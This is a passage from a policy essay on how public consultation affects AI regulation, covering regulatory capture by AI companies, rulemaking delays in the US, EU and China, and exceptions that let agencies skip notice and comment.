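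Consulting after a rule is issued lets officials correct an overbroad ban or an unrealistic deadline, but a wrong concept is harder to remove. If a rule defines dangerous models by the computation used to train them, an agency can keep adjusting the threshold while companies, auditors and other governments build their own systems around the wrong quantity. Supporters of acting early can answer that slow lawmaking can lead to the same mistake. The AI Act also ended up with a computation threshold, although negotiators added it long after the public consultation had closed.

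Speed also helps whoever is in office. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on exports of advanced AI chips and models. The rule took effect that day, and comments were due by 15 May, when companies also had to start complying, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). On 13 May, the department, now under President Trump, announced that it would rescind the rule. New presidents have also frozen their predecessors' unfinished rules, and agencies have often relied on good cause to carry out the freeze, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*.

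Kovacs (2018) replies that slow procedure has already given presidents more power. When agencies cannot respond in time to an election or a new problem, the president acts instead. If so, the realistic alternative to a quick rule with later comments may be a presidential order or a letter with no comments at all. Recent AI policy fits this description. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* in October 2026 that the administration had not even published its framework for vetting AI models. Kovacs's own remedy, however, is for courts to drop the requirements they have added to the Administrative Procedure Act, which would make comment before a rule less burdensome but would not move it to afterwards.

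Pierce's view of the *State Farm* decision has also shifted. In 2012 he recalled that it had dismayed him and most of his colleagues, but he now wants the Supreme Court to keep it.

People who want lasting AI safeguards have the most to lose from a general power to skip prior consultation, because a later administration could use it to remove those safeguards. Congress could instead let rules on one named danger take effect before consultation and require the ordinary procedure to repeal them. Officials could then act early, but they would be slow to remove a rule that proved unnecessary.

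## The case that consultation favours the well resourced

Anyone may comment on a draft rule, but an effective comment takes staff who know that the draft exists, can read several hundred pages of it and can supply evidence that a judge would take seriously. AI companies employ such people, but most people judged by AI systems do not. Critics therefore say that consultation is unequal in practice even though it is formally open, and that the comments officials receive lean towards those with the resources to write them. Goodwin calls the American procedure an "open door" model, in which an agency invites everyone to comment on equal terms and then waits for responses.

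### Who has a reason to write

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group may do little to defend an interest its members share. Suppose a draft rule requires audits of hiring software. Ten vendors would each pay $2 million a year, and five million job applicants would each gain $10 a year from fairer decisions. The rule would bring applicants $50 million a year and cost vendors $20 million. But a vendor could sensibly spend $100,000 on lawyers to fight it, whereas hardly any applicant would give up a weekend to defend a $10 gain. Each applicant would also get the $10 if others did the work, and so may be tempted to leave it to them, which economists call free riding.

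Vendors are tempted to free-ride too, but ten companies can easily see which of them hasn't paid, and one may have enough at stake to pay for everyone. Engstrom (2013) describes this as the classic account of capture, in which some interests win repeatedly because the others find it harder to organise.

Unions, charities and foundations do pay for comments, so there is more activity than Olson's theory predicts. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* argues that if ordinary people have a voice in agency decisions at all, it is through organised pressure campaigns. A campaign can gather thousands of signatures cheaply, but evidence costs more to produce. To show that a proposed audit would miss some kinds of discrimination, a group might have to run several hiring programs on thousands of job applications and write up the results.

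Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 American consultations on AI. They excluded 10,452 because these were shorter than two pages and probably contained little of substance. Individuals had written about 80% of the excluded comments.

### Too much information

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that the procedure makes this inequality worse. Appeal courts limit the length of written arguments, so lawyers have to decide which points matter. Agencies set no such limits, the law requires them to consider everything they receive, and commenters bear none of the burden of reading it. Wagner calls this "filter failure".

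A company with a large staff can send a long technical comment and follow it with letters, meetings, memoranda and petitions. Every other participant has to read this material to keep up. As the work grows and the issue becomes harder to explain to donors, small groups drop out, sometimes halfway through. Officials are left with one well-informed participant, which can also sue them. They may resist, but they are likely to concede some points, and as a deadline approaches they may be relieved to adopt the industry's wording. Wagner calls the result information capture. It can happen without bribes or promises of jobs, and even if the companies never meant to exclude anyone.

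Wagner worked mainly from pollution rules, and the evidence on AI is mixed. Tran and colleagues found that civil society groups and universities cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Over half of the citations to a commenter's own organisation's work came from 38 commenters, only ten of which were businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in comments alone.

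That is a weak test of Wagner's claim. It compares comments of equal length, although Wagner's complaint is about length, and it leaves out reports that commenters had attached. However, only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, too few to suggest a flood of material. The researchers also could not say whether the citations influenced anyone, because many of the consultations had not led to a rule.

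### Before the draft

Companies can also talk to officials before there is a draft to comment on. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. A think-tank executive told them that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. Like Goodwin, the executive thought the period before a draft exists might matter most. Companies also helped to draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

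Defenders of consultation point out that these contacts would continue without open comment, so they show only that open comment does little to offset an advantage companies already have. Wagner makes the stronger claim that a duty to consider unlimited comments adds to that advantage.

### A test for capture

People often say "regulatory capture" when they mean that a company got what it wanted. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it more narrowly, as regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore do three things:

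- state what the public interest is in the case, in a form that others could show to be wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

Suppose a draft rule required outside experts to test AI models before release, and the final rule let developers test their own. A critic might argue that the change went against the public interest because outside testers catch more dangerous faults, but would still have to show that developers' lobbying caused it. The agency might have made the same change without any lobbying if it had found only enough qualified testers for a fifth of the models.

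Influence alone therefore does not prove capture, and neither does benefit to the industry, which could come from coincidence, official error or a rule that happens to help everyone. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture ever since, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

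Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard for capture may miss some real cases, but they think people are currently too quick to find it. The standard also excludes much of what Wagner describes, because information capture can happen without anyone intending it. A rule might favour one side because only that side could afford to comment, and still not be captured in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Critics of consultation may not need to call this capture, since unequal participation is a fault in the procedure whether or not a company set out to cause it.

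Capture also comes in degrees. If a rule would have brought the public $100 million in benefits and industry pressure reduced this to $60 million, Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak, because the rule is still better than none. If the pressure turned the benefit into a loss, they would call it strong, and the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or replaced. Some writers treat the danger of capture as a reason to hold back on regulating AI, but it is one only if the capture is likely to be strong. *Law Proofing the Future (2026)* plausibly warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to capture instead, since the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

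### How AI companies exert influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in 17 sessions. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

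| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss, for example by warning of a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby through private meetings, briefings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or supply the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their models or publish only flattering ones | 9 |
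| Status | Officials defer to celebrated executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets | 7 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay or disrupt the process | 1 |

The numbers count the interviews that raised each channel and don't measure how well the channel works. Information overload, the channel closest to Wagner's theory, came up once, when an expert mentioned the many industry comments on the AI Risk Management Framework. Interviewees spoke well of notice and comment as a way for individuals and civil society groups to reach officials.

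Most of the experts interviewed did not think that American AI policy was already captured. They worried mainly that industry would bring about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. The interviews also show how hard the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is to meet for AI. The experts named 14 goals for regulation, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm. A rule that slowed the release of new models would look captured to someone who prioritised innovation and sensible to someone who prioritised preventing harm.

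In the largest later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms they had identified as enabling capture. Of these articles, 25 came from their own collection and 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits. The researchers found 249 instances. Cases of companies disregarding or reinterpreting existing laws were especially common, as were attempts to shape public debate. They think policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

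The study is a good catalogue of methods, but the researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Two of them labelled each of the 100 articles separately, and in 35 they did not agree on a single mechanism until they had discussed it. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection and 3% of the Reuters ones, so the results depended heavily on who chose the articles. They also counted a government's repetition of industry arguments as an instance of capture, whether or not any rule changed. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the study therefore leaves open whether policy moved, and why.

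### When industry is right

Wei and colleagues consider some industry involvement inevitable and desirable, because officials need information that companies have, including the cost of complying with a rule. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) goes further and defends close relations between agencies and industry. But a company can exaggerate its costs to a friendly regulator as easily as to a hostile one.

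Companies also disagree with one another, as the insurers and carmakers did in *State Farm*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, and that schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies would lobby an AI regulator too. But companies with opposite interests on one question can agree on another. For example, developers that disagree about open models may all oppose outside testing. Wei and colleagues heard that governments often defer to an apparent industry consensus, and that large companies tend to have more control over the trade associations that present it. Tran and colleagues found that these associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so a company can leave the legal argument to its association.

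A regulator may also side with industry because industry has the better argument. Shapiro, in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, notes that when an agency adopts policies its industry favours, it can be hard to tell whether the agency is captured. The whitefish processors in *Nova Scotia* had an obvious financial interest in avoiding the botulism rule, but their objection to it had merit. A procedure that gave less weight to comments because companies wrote them would have undervalued that objection.

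### Changing who is heard

Goodwin proposes that agencies write an engagement plan for each rule before they draft it. Officials would list the groups the rule affects, what each is likely to know and what might keep it from taking part. They would then try to reach each group when its knowledge is most useful. For example, they might use focus groups to compare possible designs and a quick online hearing to find sources of evidence. An agency preparing a rule on hiring software could visit job centres and pay for interpreters, instead of relying on rejected applicants to read the Federal Register. If one industry dominated the subject, the agency could limit that industry's private contacts with officials, or the number of pages it submitted, until the draft came out. The agency would publish a statement with the draft and another with the final rule, saying whom it had heard from and what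 had changed as a result. Goodwin thinks a president could order this without a new law.

The plans would take time and money at the start, which Goodwin expects agencies to recover through fewer lawsuits later. That seems optimistic, because companies sue when a rule is expensive for them, and the new statements would give their lawyers something else to challenge. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, argues more generally that procedural rules discourage capture only indirectly and can make it worse.

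A publicly funded advocate would address free riding more directly, because everyone would pay for it through taxes. The EXPERTS Act, a bill from progressive members of Congress, would create an Office of Public Advocate to support individuals and underrepresented groups in notice and comment. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission already has an office that trains the public to take part in its proceedings. An advocate with its own engineers could do more, such as testing hiring software once on behalf of all five million applicants. But somebody would have to decide what the advocate should argue for. Patients waiting for a new diagnostic program, for example, may want a looser rule than patients who were misdiagnosed by an old one. Congress could also cut the office's budget if the office angered companies that lobby lawmakers.

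Governments could require officials to disclose their private meetings so that competitors, journalists and advocacy groups could see and answer companies' claims. One expert told Wei and colleagues that disclosing lobbyists' meetings might help slightly, but most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough. Disclosure mostly helps people who already had time to read the draft, because few others have time to read the disclosures.

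Wagner proposes that judges defer more readily to rules that have drawn vigorous argument from several sides, which would give agency officials a reason to seek out the missing side. Wagner would also give agency experts an early period to develop ideas away from lobbyists and without the threat of lawsuits. Wei and colleagues put more weight on expertise. They want governments to employ more technical staff and universities to have research money that does not come from AI companies. They also warn that wider engagement can slow policy down. Public advocates and government engineers would probably cause the least delay, since they could do much of their work during the comment period that agencies already allow.

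## How much time consultation takes

American agencies usually accept comments on a draft rule for thirty or sixty days, but a major rule takes years. Officials also spend that time on research and economic analysis, on reviews inside the agency and at the White House, on protecting the text from lawsuits, and sometimes on waiting for a superior to take an interest. Critics of consultation tend to blame it for all of that time.

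### Where the years go

*Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is the most useful attempt to break down the time rulemaking takes. GAO examined 16 significant rules that four agencies issued between 2006 and 2008, and asked officials when work on each one began. On average, the rules took just over four years. The slowest, on drug labels for physicians, took nearly fourteen.

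By GAO's figures, agencies took an average of about 2.6 years to publish a draft and about 1.6 more to issue the final rule. A sixty-day comment period would make up only 4% of the total. Consultation takes more than that, because officials must then read the comments, answer them and sometimes redo their analysis. But the 1.6 years also include a second round of internal and White House review, and the agencies had no records separating the time spent on each. In one case, the Food and Drug Administration published the draft and final text on the same day, without waiting for comments, and the rule still took eleven months.

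Officials told GAO that time depended on how complex the subject was, how many reviews the rule had to pass and whether it stayed a priority. Rules with a deadline from Congress or a court could move ahead of others. The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which as an independent agency does not send its drafts to the White House, took just over a year on average, while the Environmental Protection Agency's rules took five and a half years. The difference may reflect simpler subjects as well as the lack of White House review, since a rule on online forums for shareholders is simpler than one on chemicals in drinking water. An earlier study of 150 Environmental Protection Agency rules, described in The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), found hardly any link between White House review and duration.

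Sixteen rules are too few to give a reliable average. Public Citizen (2016), a campaign group that wants stronger regulation, found that economically significant rules (roughly those with an effect of $100 million a year or more) completed in 2015 had taken 3.4 years on average, the longest in records going back to 1996. *What Regulatory Ossification*, from the Cato Institute, a think tank that usually wants less regulation, gives a median of 401 days from the first entry in the government's regulatory agenda to the final rule, excluding lawsuits. Both figures can be right, because a few very slow rules raise an average but barely change a median.

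Some agencies add an extra round of comment, called an advance notice, before they have a draft. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules with an advance notice took 4.4 years on average, twice as long as those without one. However, Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that agencies may use advance notices mainly for rules that are already complicated or contentious, in which case the difficulty of the rules would explain the delay. Nearly every study of the subject has this problem, because agencies don't assign procedures to rules at random.

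### Testing the ossification claim

The political scientist Susan Yackee and the law professor Jason Yackee have done most of the systematic testing of whether extra procedural steps slow rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all federal agencies writing rules between 1983 and 2006. They compared proposals that had to go through extra steps, such as White House review or a study of the effects on small businesses, with proposals that did not. The extra steps did not significantly lengthen the process and may have shortened it, though the time savings faded or reversed as a proposal got older. One possible explanation is that agencies push their most important rules hardest, and those rules also attract the most review.

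Yackee and Yackee's 2012 study of the Interior Department went further back, and anyone who argues for acting first has to answer it. Ossification is supposed to have set in during the mid-1970s, when courts, presidents and Congress tightened their supervision, so a fair test needs rules from before then. The Interior Department was a good choice because its main agencies had existed throughout and its work ranges from hunting to mining. They collected 2,792 proposed rules from 1950 to 1990, matched them by hand to the final rules, and compared the periods before and after the mid-1970s.

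| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules that became final | about 89% | about 88% |
| Rules final within about 200 days of the draft | about 80% | about 40% |
| Rules final within a year of the draft | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a final rule from the National Park Service | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. So officials did not give up on notice and comment or abandon more of their drafts, but they clearly became slower. Only 17 of the department's rules took five years or more. Whether officials became too slow depends on what the extra months achieved. In 1959 the Park Service dismissed the public's views on a rule for two national parks in a sentence saying that it had considered all relevant matters. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments on signs and structures in a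 park opposite the White House.

The time needed varies by type of rule, so an overall average can mislead. After 1974, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished virtually all of its ordinary rules, such as those on hunting, within a year, but fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules, which involve harder science and more bitter politics. Rules on advanced AI models will probably be more like the endangered species rules.

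Besides objecting to the sample, Pierce argues that the time was measured from too late a point. A study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on air pollution found an average of four years before the draft and a year and a half after it. On that ratio, he suggests, most of the Interior rules would have taken six to eight years. This seems too high, since setting a hunting season takes much less preparation than setting an emissions limit, but GAO's figures support his point that most of the work comes before the draft. He also argues that the two periods are the wrong ones to compare, because the courts had begun slowing agencies down well before 1975 and the Supreme Court removed some of the burden in 1973 and 1978. That objection is less persuasive, because the Interior Department was not badly slowed in the 1960s, even if other agencies were.

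The newest test covers the US states, which write many of the country's AI rules. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies across all fifty states. The leaders reported issuing numerous rules, apparently quickly, and the results cast doubt on the idea that procedural requirements hold them back, though leaders may overstate how fast their agencies work. California's privacy regulator took about ten months to move its rules on automated decision-making technology from formal draft to approval, which is slow for an AI company but not for the Environmental Protection Agency.

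### Rules that nobody proposed

All these studies cover only rules that an agency at least proposed or listed in its plans. If officials drop an idea before that point because they expect years of work and a lawsuit, it does not appear in the data. Ossification may do most of its harm this way, but Yackee and Yackee acknowledge in their 2012 study that they could not test for it.

Yackee and Yackee (2016) later looked for rules that were never issued. In *From Legislation to Regulation*, they listed the statutes that had authorised a number of federal agencies to make rules over more than forty years, and checked whether rules followed. Often none did. Agencies were more likely to act when Congress ordered them to or set a deadline, but in a relatively large minority of cases they issued nothing even after a clear command.

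This shows that many rules are not issued, but not why. Possible reasons include fear of procedure, small budgets, lack of interest and a president who disagrees with the statute. In the Interior Department, the two main agencies whose output fell had also lost funding and, for a time, the attention of Congress.

Evidence on lawsuits makes the fear look exaggerated, though it can't rule it out. The law professor William Jordan followed 61 cases between 1985 and 1995 in which the main federal appeals court for agency cases sent a rule back. In all but five, the agency recovered at least part of what it wanted, usually by explaining its decision better. Officials may still write longer drafts than they need, or none at all, because they fear losing in court. Agencies also don't seem to be replacing rules with guidance on a large scale. From 1996 to 2006, five agencies issued an average of only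 eight significant guidance documents for every hundred binding rules.

### Why Europe postponed its high-risk duties

The largest delay in AI regulation so far came after the law was finished. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices were due a year later. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of twelve months. EU institutions hurriedly prepared the amendment that set these dates, and it appeared in the Official Journal only nine days before the first duties would have begun.

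In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council gave two main reasons for the regulation. Harmonised standards were late, and so were the national authorities and testing arrangements that the AI Act relies on. Companies therefore faced a heavier burden than lawmakers had expected. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which reported the political deal in May, also gives the aim of having standards and support measures ready first. By then, competitiveness had also become a priority for national leaders, so the late standards were probably not the only reason.

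A company can in principle comply without a standard, but it then has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy means and prove that its interpretation is correct. The AI standards specialist Adam Leon Smith compares this to the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. Until standards arrived in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an outside body to assess their products instead of doing it themselves.

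The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. At the end of the public comment period, known as the enquiry, the national standards bodies vote on the draft and the committee goes through the comments. A second, formal vote normally follows. The whole process requires consensus, meaning that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point, though unanimity isn't needed. If hospitals, software companies and consumer groups want three different measures of accuracy, the committee must keep looking for wording they can all accept, and the same wording may have to suit both a program that reads X-rays and one that marks exams.

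Smith blames the delay on this search for agreement, a tight timetable with limited resources, and the novelty of the subject, since there was no established practice for some of the Act's requirements. The European cement industry has waited more than a decade for a revised standard, even though cement changes more slowly than AI.

Hundreds of experts take part, and Smith describes heated arguments over working methods and over who may participate. National standards bodies nominate the experts, whose employers usually pay for their time, which favours large companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group critical of business lobbying, counted 143 committee members in January 2025 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies. That month, a complainant also questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency and mix of experts, according to a separate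 European Ombudsman file. So in this case, taking a long time and involving many people did not make the process balanced.

The open public comment was a small part of the delay. In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the public enquiry would stay open to everyone, but if the national bodies voted in favour at that stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and hold any comments for the next version. They called this exceptional and temporary. In effect they kept the comment period but postponed the duty to act on the comments, which is close to the American interim final rule.

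Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that one of the main standards, on how a company organises its quality checks, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and came into force on 14 October. It was adopted a little over three years after the Commission requested it and eleven months later than planned. Without the public enquiry, which took about three months, it would have been about eight months late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials still review each finished standard against the Act before companies that follow it are presumed to comply.

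### China's thirty days

China is the usual example of quick consultation. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI services on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It and six other government bodies published the final text on 13 July, and the measures took effect on 15 August. The short consultation was evidently enough to fix a requirement that no chatbot could have met, which was that generated content be true and accurate. The final text instead asks providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate. It also excludes research and services that are not offered to the public in China.

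The other Chinese AI rules each had a comment period of about a month, but the time from draft to final text varied greatly.

| Subject | Draft | Final text published | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | January 2022 | about 4 months |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2022 | December 2022 | about 10 months |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | July 2023 | about 3 months |
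| Facial recognition | August 2023 | March 2025 | about 19 months |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | March 2025 | about 6 months |

The regulator again allowed about a month for comments on its December 2025 draft on chatbots that imitate human companions. Since the comment period hardly changed, something else must explain the difference between three months and nineteen. The most likely factors are how urgent the leadership thought the subject was and how many ministries had to agree.

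China's regulator saves time mainly after the comment period closes. It does not have to publish an answer to each serious objection, and companies can't ask a court to cancel a national rule because an answer was poor. An American agency with a thirty-day comment period and the usual duty to respond would not finish in three months. The drawback of China's approach is that outsiders can't tell which comments the regulator considered or why it rejected others.

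### A reporting rule that ran out of time

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models. The department published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024. It would have required quarterly reports from companies planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The reports would have covered the companies' security measures and safety test results. Comments closed on 11 October.

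The department had issued no final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal seems to have gone no further. The order had been in force for nearly fifteen months. Drafting the proposal took more than ten of them, and the comment period took one.

Skipping public comment might have got the reporting rule out in time, but the rule might still not have survived. The same department issued its chip export rule without prior comment, and the new administration still moved to rescind it. A faster start in 2023 would have helped the reporting rule more than skipping the month of comment in 2024.

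### A break-even calculation

Consulting first is worth the wait if the errors it prevents would have cost more than the delay. Let *p* be the chance that commenters point out a serious error that officials would otherwise have missed, *C* the cost of that error, *d* the months of delay, and *h* the net harm that each month without the rule allows. Consultation then pays for itself if

*p* × *C* > *d* × *h*

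Suppose an agency wants hospitals to test diagnostic software before using it (the numbers here are invented). The rule would prevent $4 million of harm a month, net of testing costs. Consulting first would delay it by five months, one for comments and four for reading and answering them, at a cost of $20 million. If the draft requires a test that doesn't work on older scanners, hospitals will waste $150 million on equipment before anyone corrects the mistake. Consulting first is worth the delay if officials think the chance that commenters will catch such an error is greater than 20/150, or about 13%.

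| Assumption changed | Delay (months) | Harm per month | Cost of error | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $4 million | $150 million | 13% |
| Four of the five months would go on internal review anyway | 1 | $4 million | $150 million | 3% |
| Comments after the rule takes effect would save half the cost of the error | 5 | $4 million | $75 million | 27% |
| The rule guards against a rare disaster | 5 | $20 million | $150 million | 67% |

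The last row is for a disaster that would cause a $20 billion loss and has a 0.1% chance of happening each month, which makes the expected loss $20 million a month. With that much at risk, the agency would need to be fairly sure that its draft was badly wrong to justify a five-month consultation. Most AI rules, such as those on hiring software or labels for synthetic images, are closer to the first two rows.

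The arithmetic slightly favours speed because it is based on the assumption that the rule prevents harm from the first day. A rule that prescribes the wrong test may prevent very little harm, in which case delaying it by five months does almost no damage.

It also counts a dollar of harm the same no matter who suffers it. By postponing the high-risk duties, the Parliament and the Council in effect judged that sixteen months without the duties would be better than sixteen months with duties but no standards. Companies get most of the savings, while any harm falls on people such as job applicants whom a faulty program rejects in the meantime.

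## When officials may skip consultation

In the United States, Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies skip consultation for emergencies, foreign and military affairs, grants and contracts, interpretive rules and rules about their own procedures. A court can vacate a rule if the agency wrongly relies on one of these exceptions. The European Commission may skip consultation on a proposal it considers urgent, and its Better Regulation rules do not define urgency.

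American agencies often issue rules without public comment. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that about 31% of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had not gone through notice and comment. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite this count as part of their case that the Trump administration is systematically curtailing public input. The percentage alone doesn't show that, because skipping comment was also common in earlier years. The Government Accountability Office found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies published no proposed rule for about 35% of major rules and 44% of the rest. Many rules issued this way are routine, such as one closing a stretch of river during a fireworks display. The kinds of rules agencies now exempt and the reasons they give are better evidence of change.

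### Good cause

To claim good cause, an agency must publish a short statement of why comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Comment is impracticable when there is no time for it. The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the Act gives the example of air safety officials who learn from a crash investigation that a rule must change at once. Comment is unnecessary when the change is too minor to interest the public, or when the agency has no choice, for instance because Congress has already vetoed the rule. Comment is contrary to the public interest when advance notice would itself cause harm. For example, if a government announced a price freeze a month ahead, shops would raise their prices before it began.

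An agency could probably claim good cause for an emergency rule if it found criminals exploiting a flaw in a widely used AI system, but probably not if its definition of an advanced model had slowly gone out of date, because it would have had time to consult.

Courts have called the exception "essentially an emergency procedure". In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court vacated an interim rule that let makers of diesel engines pay a penalty and keep selling engines that failed a pollution standard. The rule would have helped one manufacturer whose chosen technology had not met the standard, and the judges did not consider that an emergency.

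The White House has tried to stretch the word "unnecessary" to cover repeals of unlawful rules, on the theory that nobody needs to comment on them. President Trump's April 2025 directive called for repealing rules that conflicted with any of ten recent Supreme Court decisions. Hart-Curran and Kranz object that an agency with a new reading of its statute usually still has choices, such as narrowing the rule or keeping part of it, and that comments could help it choose. In 1982 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. required comment even for the repeal of a rule that the agency had adopted defectively. The same court was more lenient in a 2026 case, but the judges in that case agreed that the statute left the agency no discretion.

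By June 2026 few agencies had relied on the theory. The Energy Department went further in April 2025, repealing a rule on water flow in showerheads a week after the president ordered it to and citing only the order as its reason. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost all showerheads already met the old limit. In December 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts rejected a similar explanation for a pause on wind power permits, so a presidential order alone is unlikely to protect a more important repeal in court.

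### Grants, foreign affairs and internal procedure

Section 553 doesn't apply to rules on an agency's staff, or on "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts", so the government can set terms for its own money and property without asking the public first. But federal money reaches most hospitals, universities and state governments, so conditions on that money can work much like general regulation.

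The Department of Health and Human Services recognised this in 1971 and promised to take comments on such rules anyway. It withdrew the promise in March 2025, arguing that the extra procedure was costly and kept it from adapting quickly. In December 2025 the Justice Department used the same exception for a rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by recipients of federal funds. The Justice Department took no comments before or after issuing the rule, which removed the parts of its regulations that treated a practice as discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that a rule changing what counts as discrimination is more than a rule about grants.

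This matters for AI because a program that scores patients or applicants has no intentions, so people who challenge one usually rely on its effects. The health department might try to use the Justice Department's reasoning to repeal its rule on patient care decision support tools without public comment, since that rule is also largely a condition of receiving federal money.

Agencies can consult even when an exception might apply. In October 2026, the General Services Administration, which does much of the federal government's buying, issued an AI policy for new contracts that officials could use immediately, before formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the policy incorporated some public comments. A separate statute on government purchasing also normally requires comment.

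Agencies may issue interpretive rules and policy statements, which include most guidance, without public comment, but they may not use them to add legal duties. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published guidance, without a comment period, on how existing discrimination law applied to hiring software. In January 2025, under the new administration, it removed the guidance from its website, again without a comment period. Employers who had redesigned their screening to fit the guidance still had to follow the law, but they no longer had the agency's explanation of it.

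An agency may also change its own organisation and procedure without comment, and may skip comment on rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function". The Justice Department claimed both exceptions in February 2026 for an interim final rule on immigration appeals, which it described as a way to make the appeals board more efficient. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), a federal district judge in Washington found that many people facing deportation would lose their appeals as a matter of course, which made the rule more than internal procedure. The judge also rejected the foreign affairs argument because it would have covered almost any immigration rule, and vacated the parts of the rule that fell outside the exceptions.

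The government appealed on 8 May 2026. Its argument could apply well beyond immigration. If a rule counted as foreign affairs whenever it involved contact with foreigners, an agency could claim the exception for almost any rule on AI services that companies sell abroad.

### Binding first, comments later

An agency that skips prior comment can still ask for comments in one of two ways. An interim final rule stays in force unless the agency changes it. A direct final rule takes effect only after a waiting period, and if anyone sends a serious objection, the agency withdraws it and starts again with an ordinary proposed rule. Direct final rules therefore suit changes that officials expect nobody to mind, such as correcting the name of a technical standard, and are unsuitable for any AI rule that a company or campaign group cares about.

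In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court made interim rules easier to defend. In 2017, three federal departments had issued interim rules that let more employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their staff's health insurance. The departments took comments afterwards and issued nearly identical final rules in 2018. An appeals court blocked the final rules, partly because officials had not shown that they considered the comments with an open mind after putting the policy into force. The Supreme Court disagreed because the interim rules contained everything the Act requires in a notice, and the Act contains no test of whether officials were open-minded.

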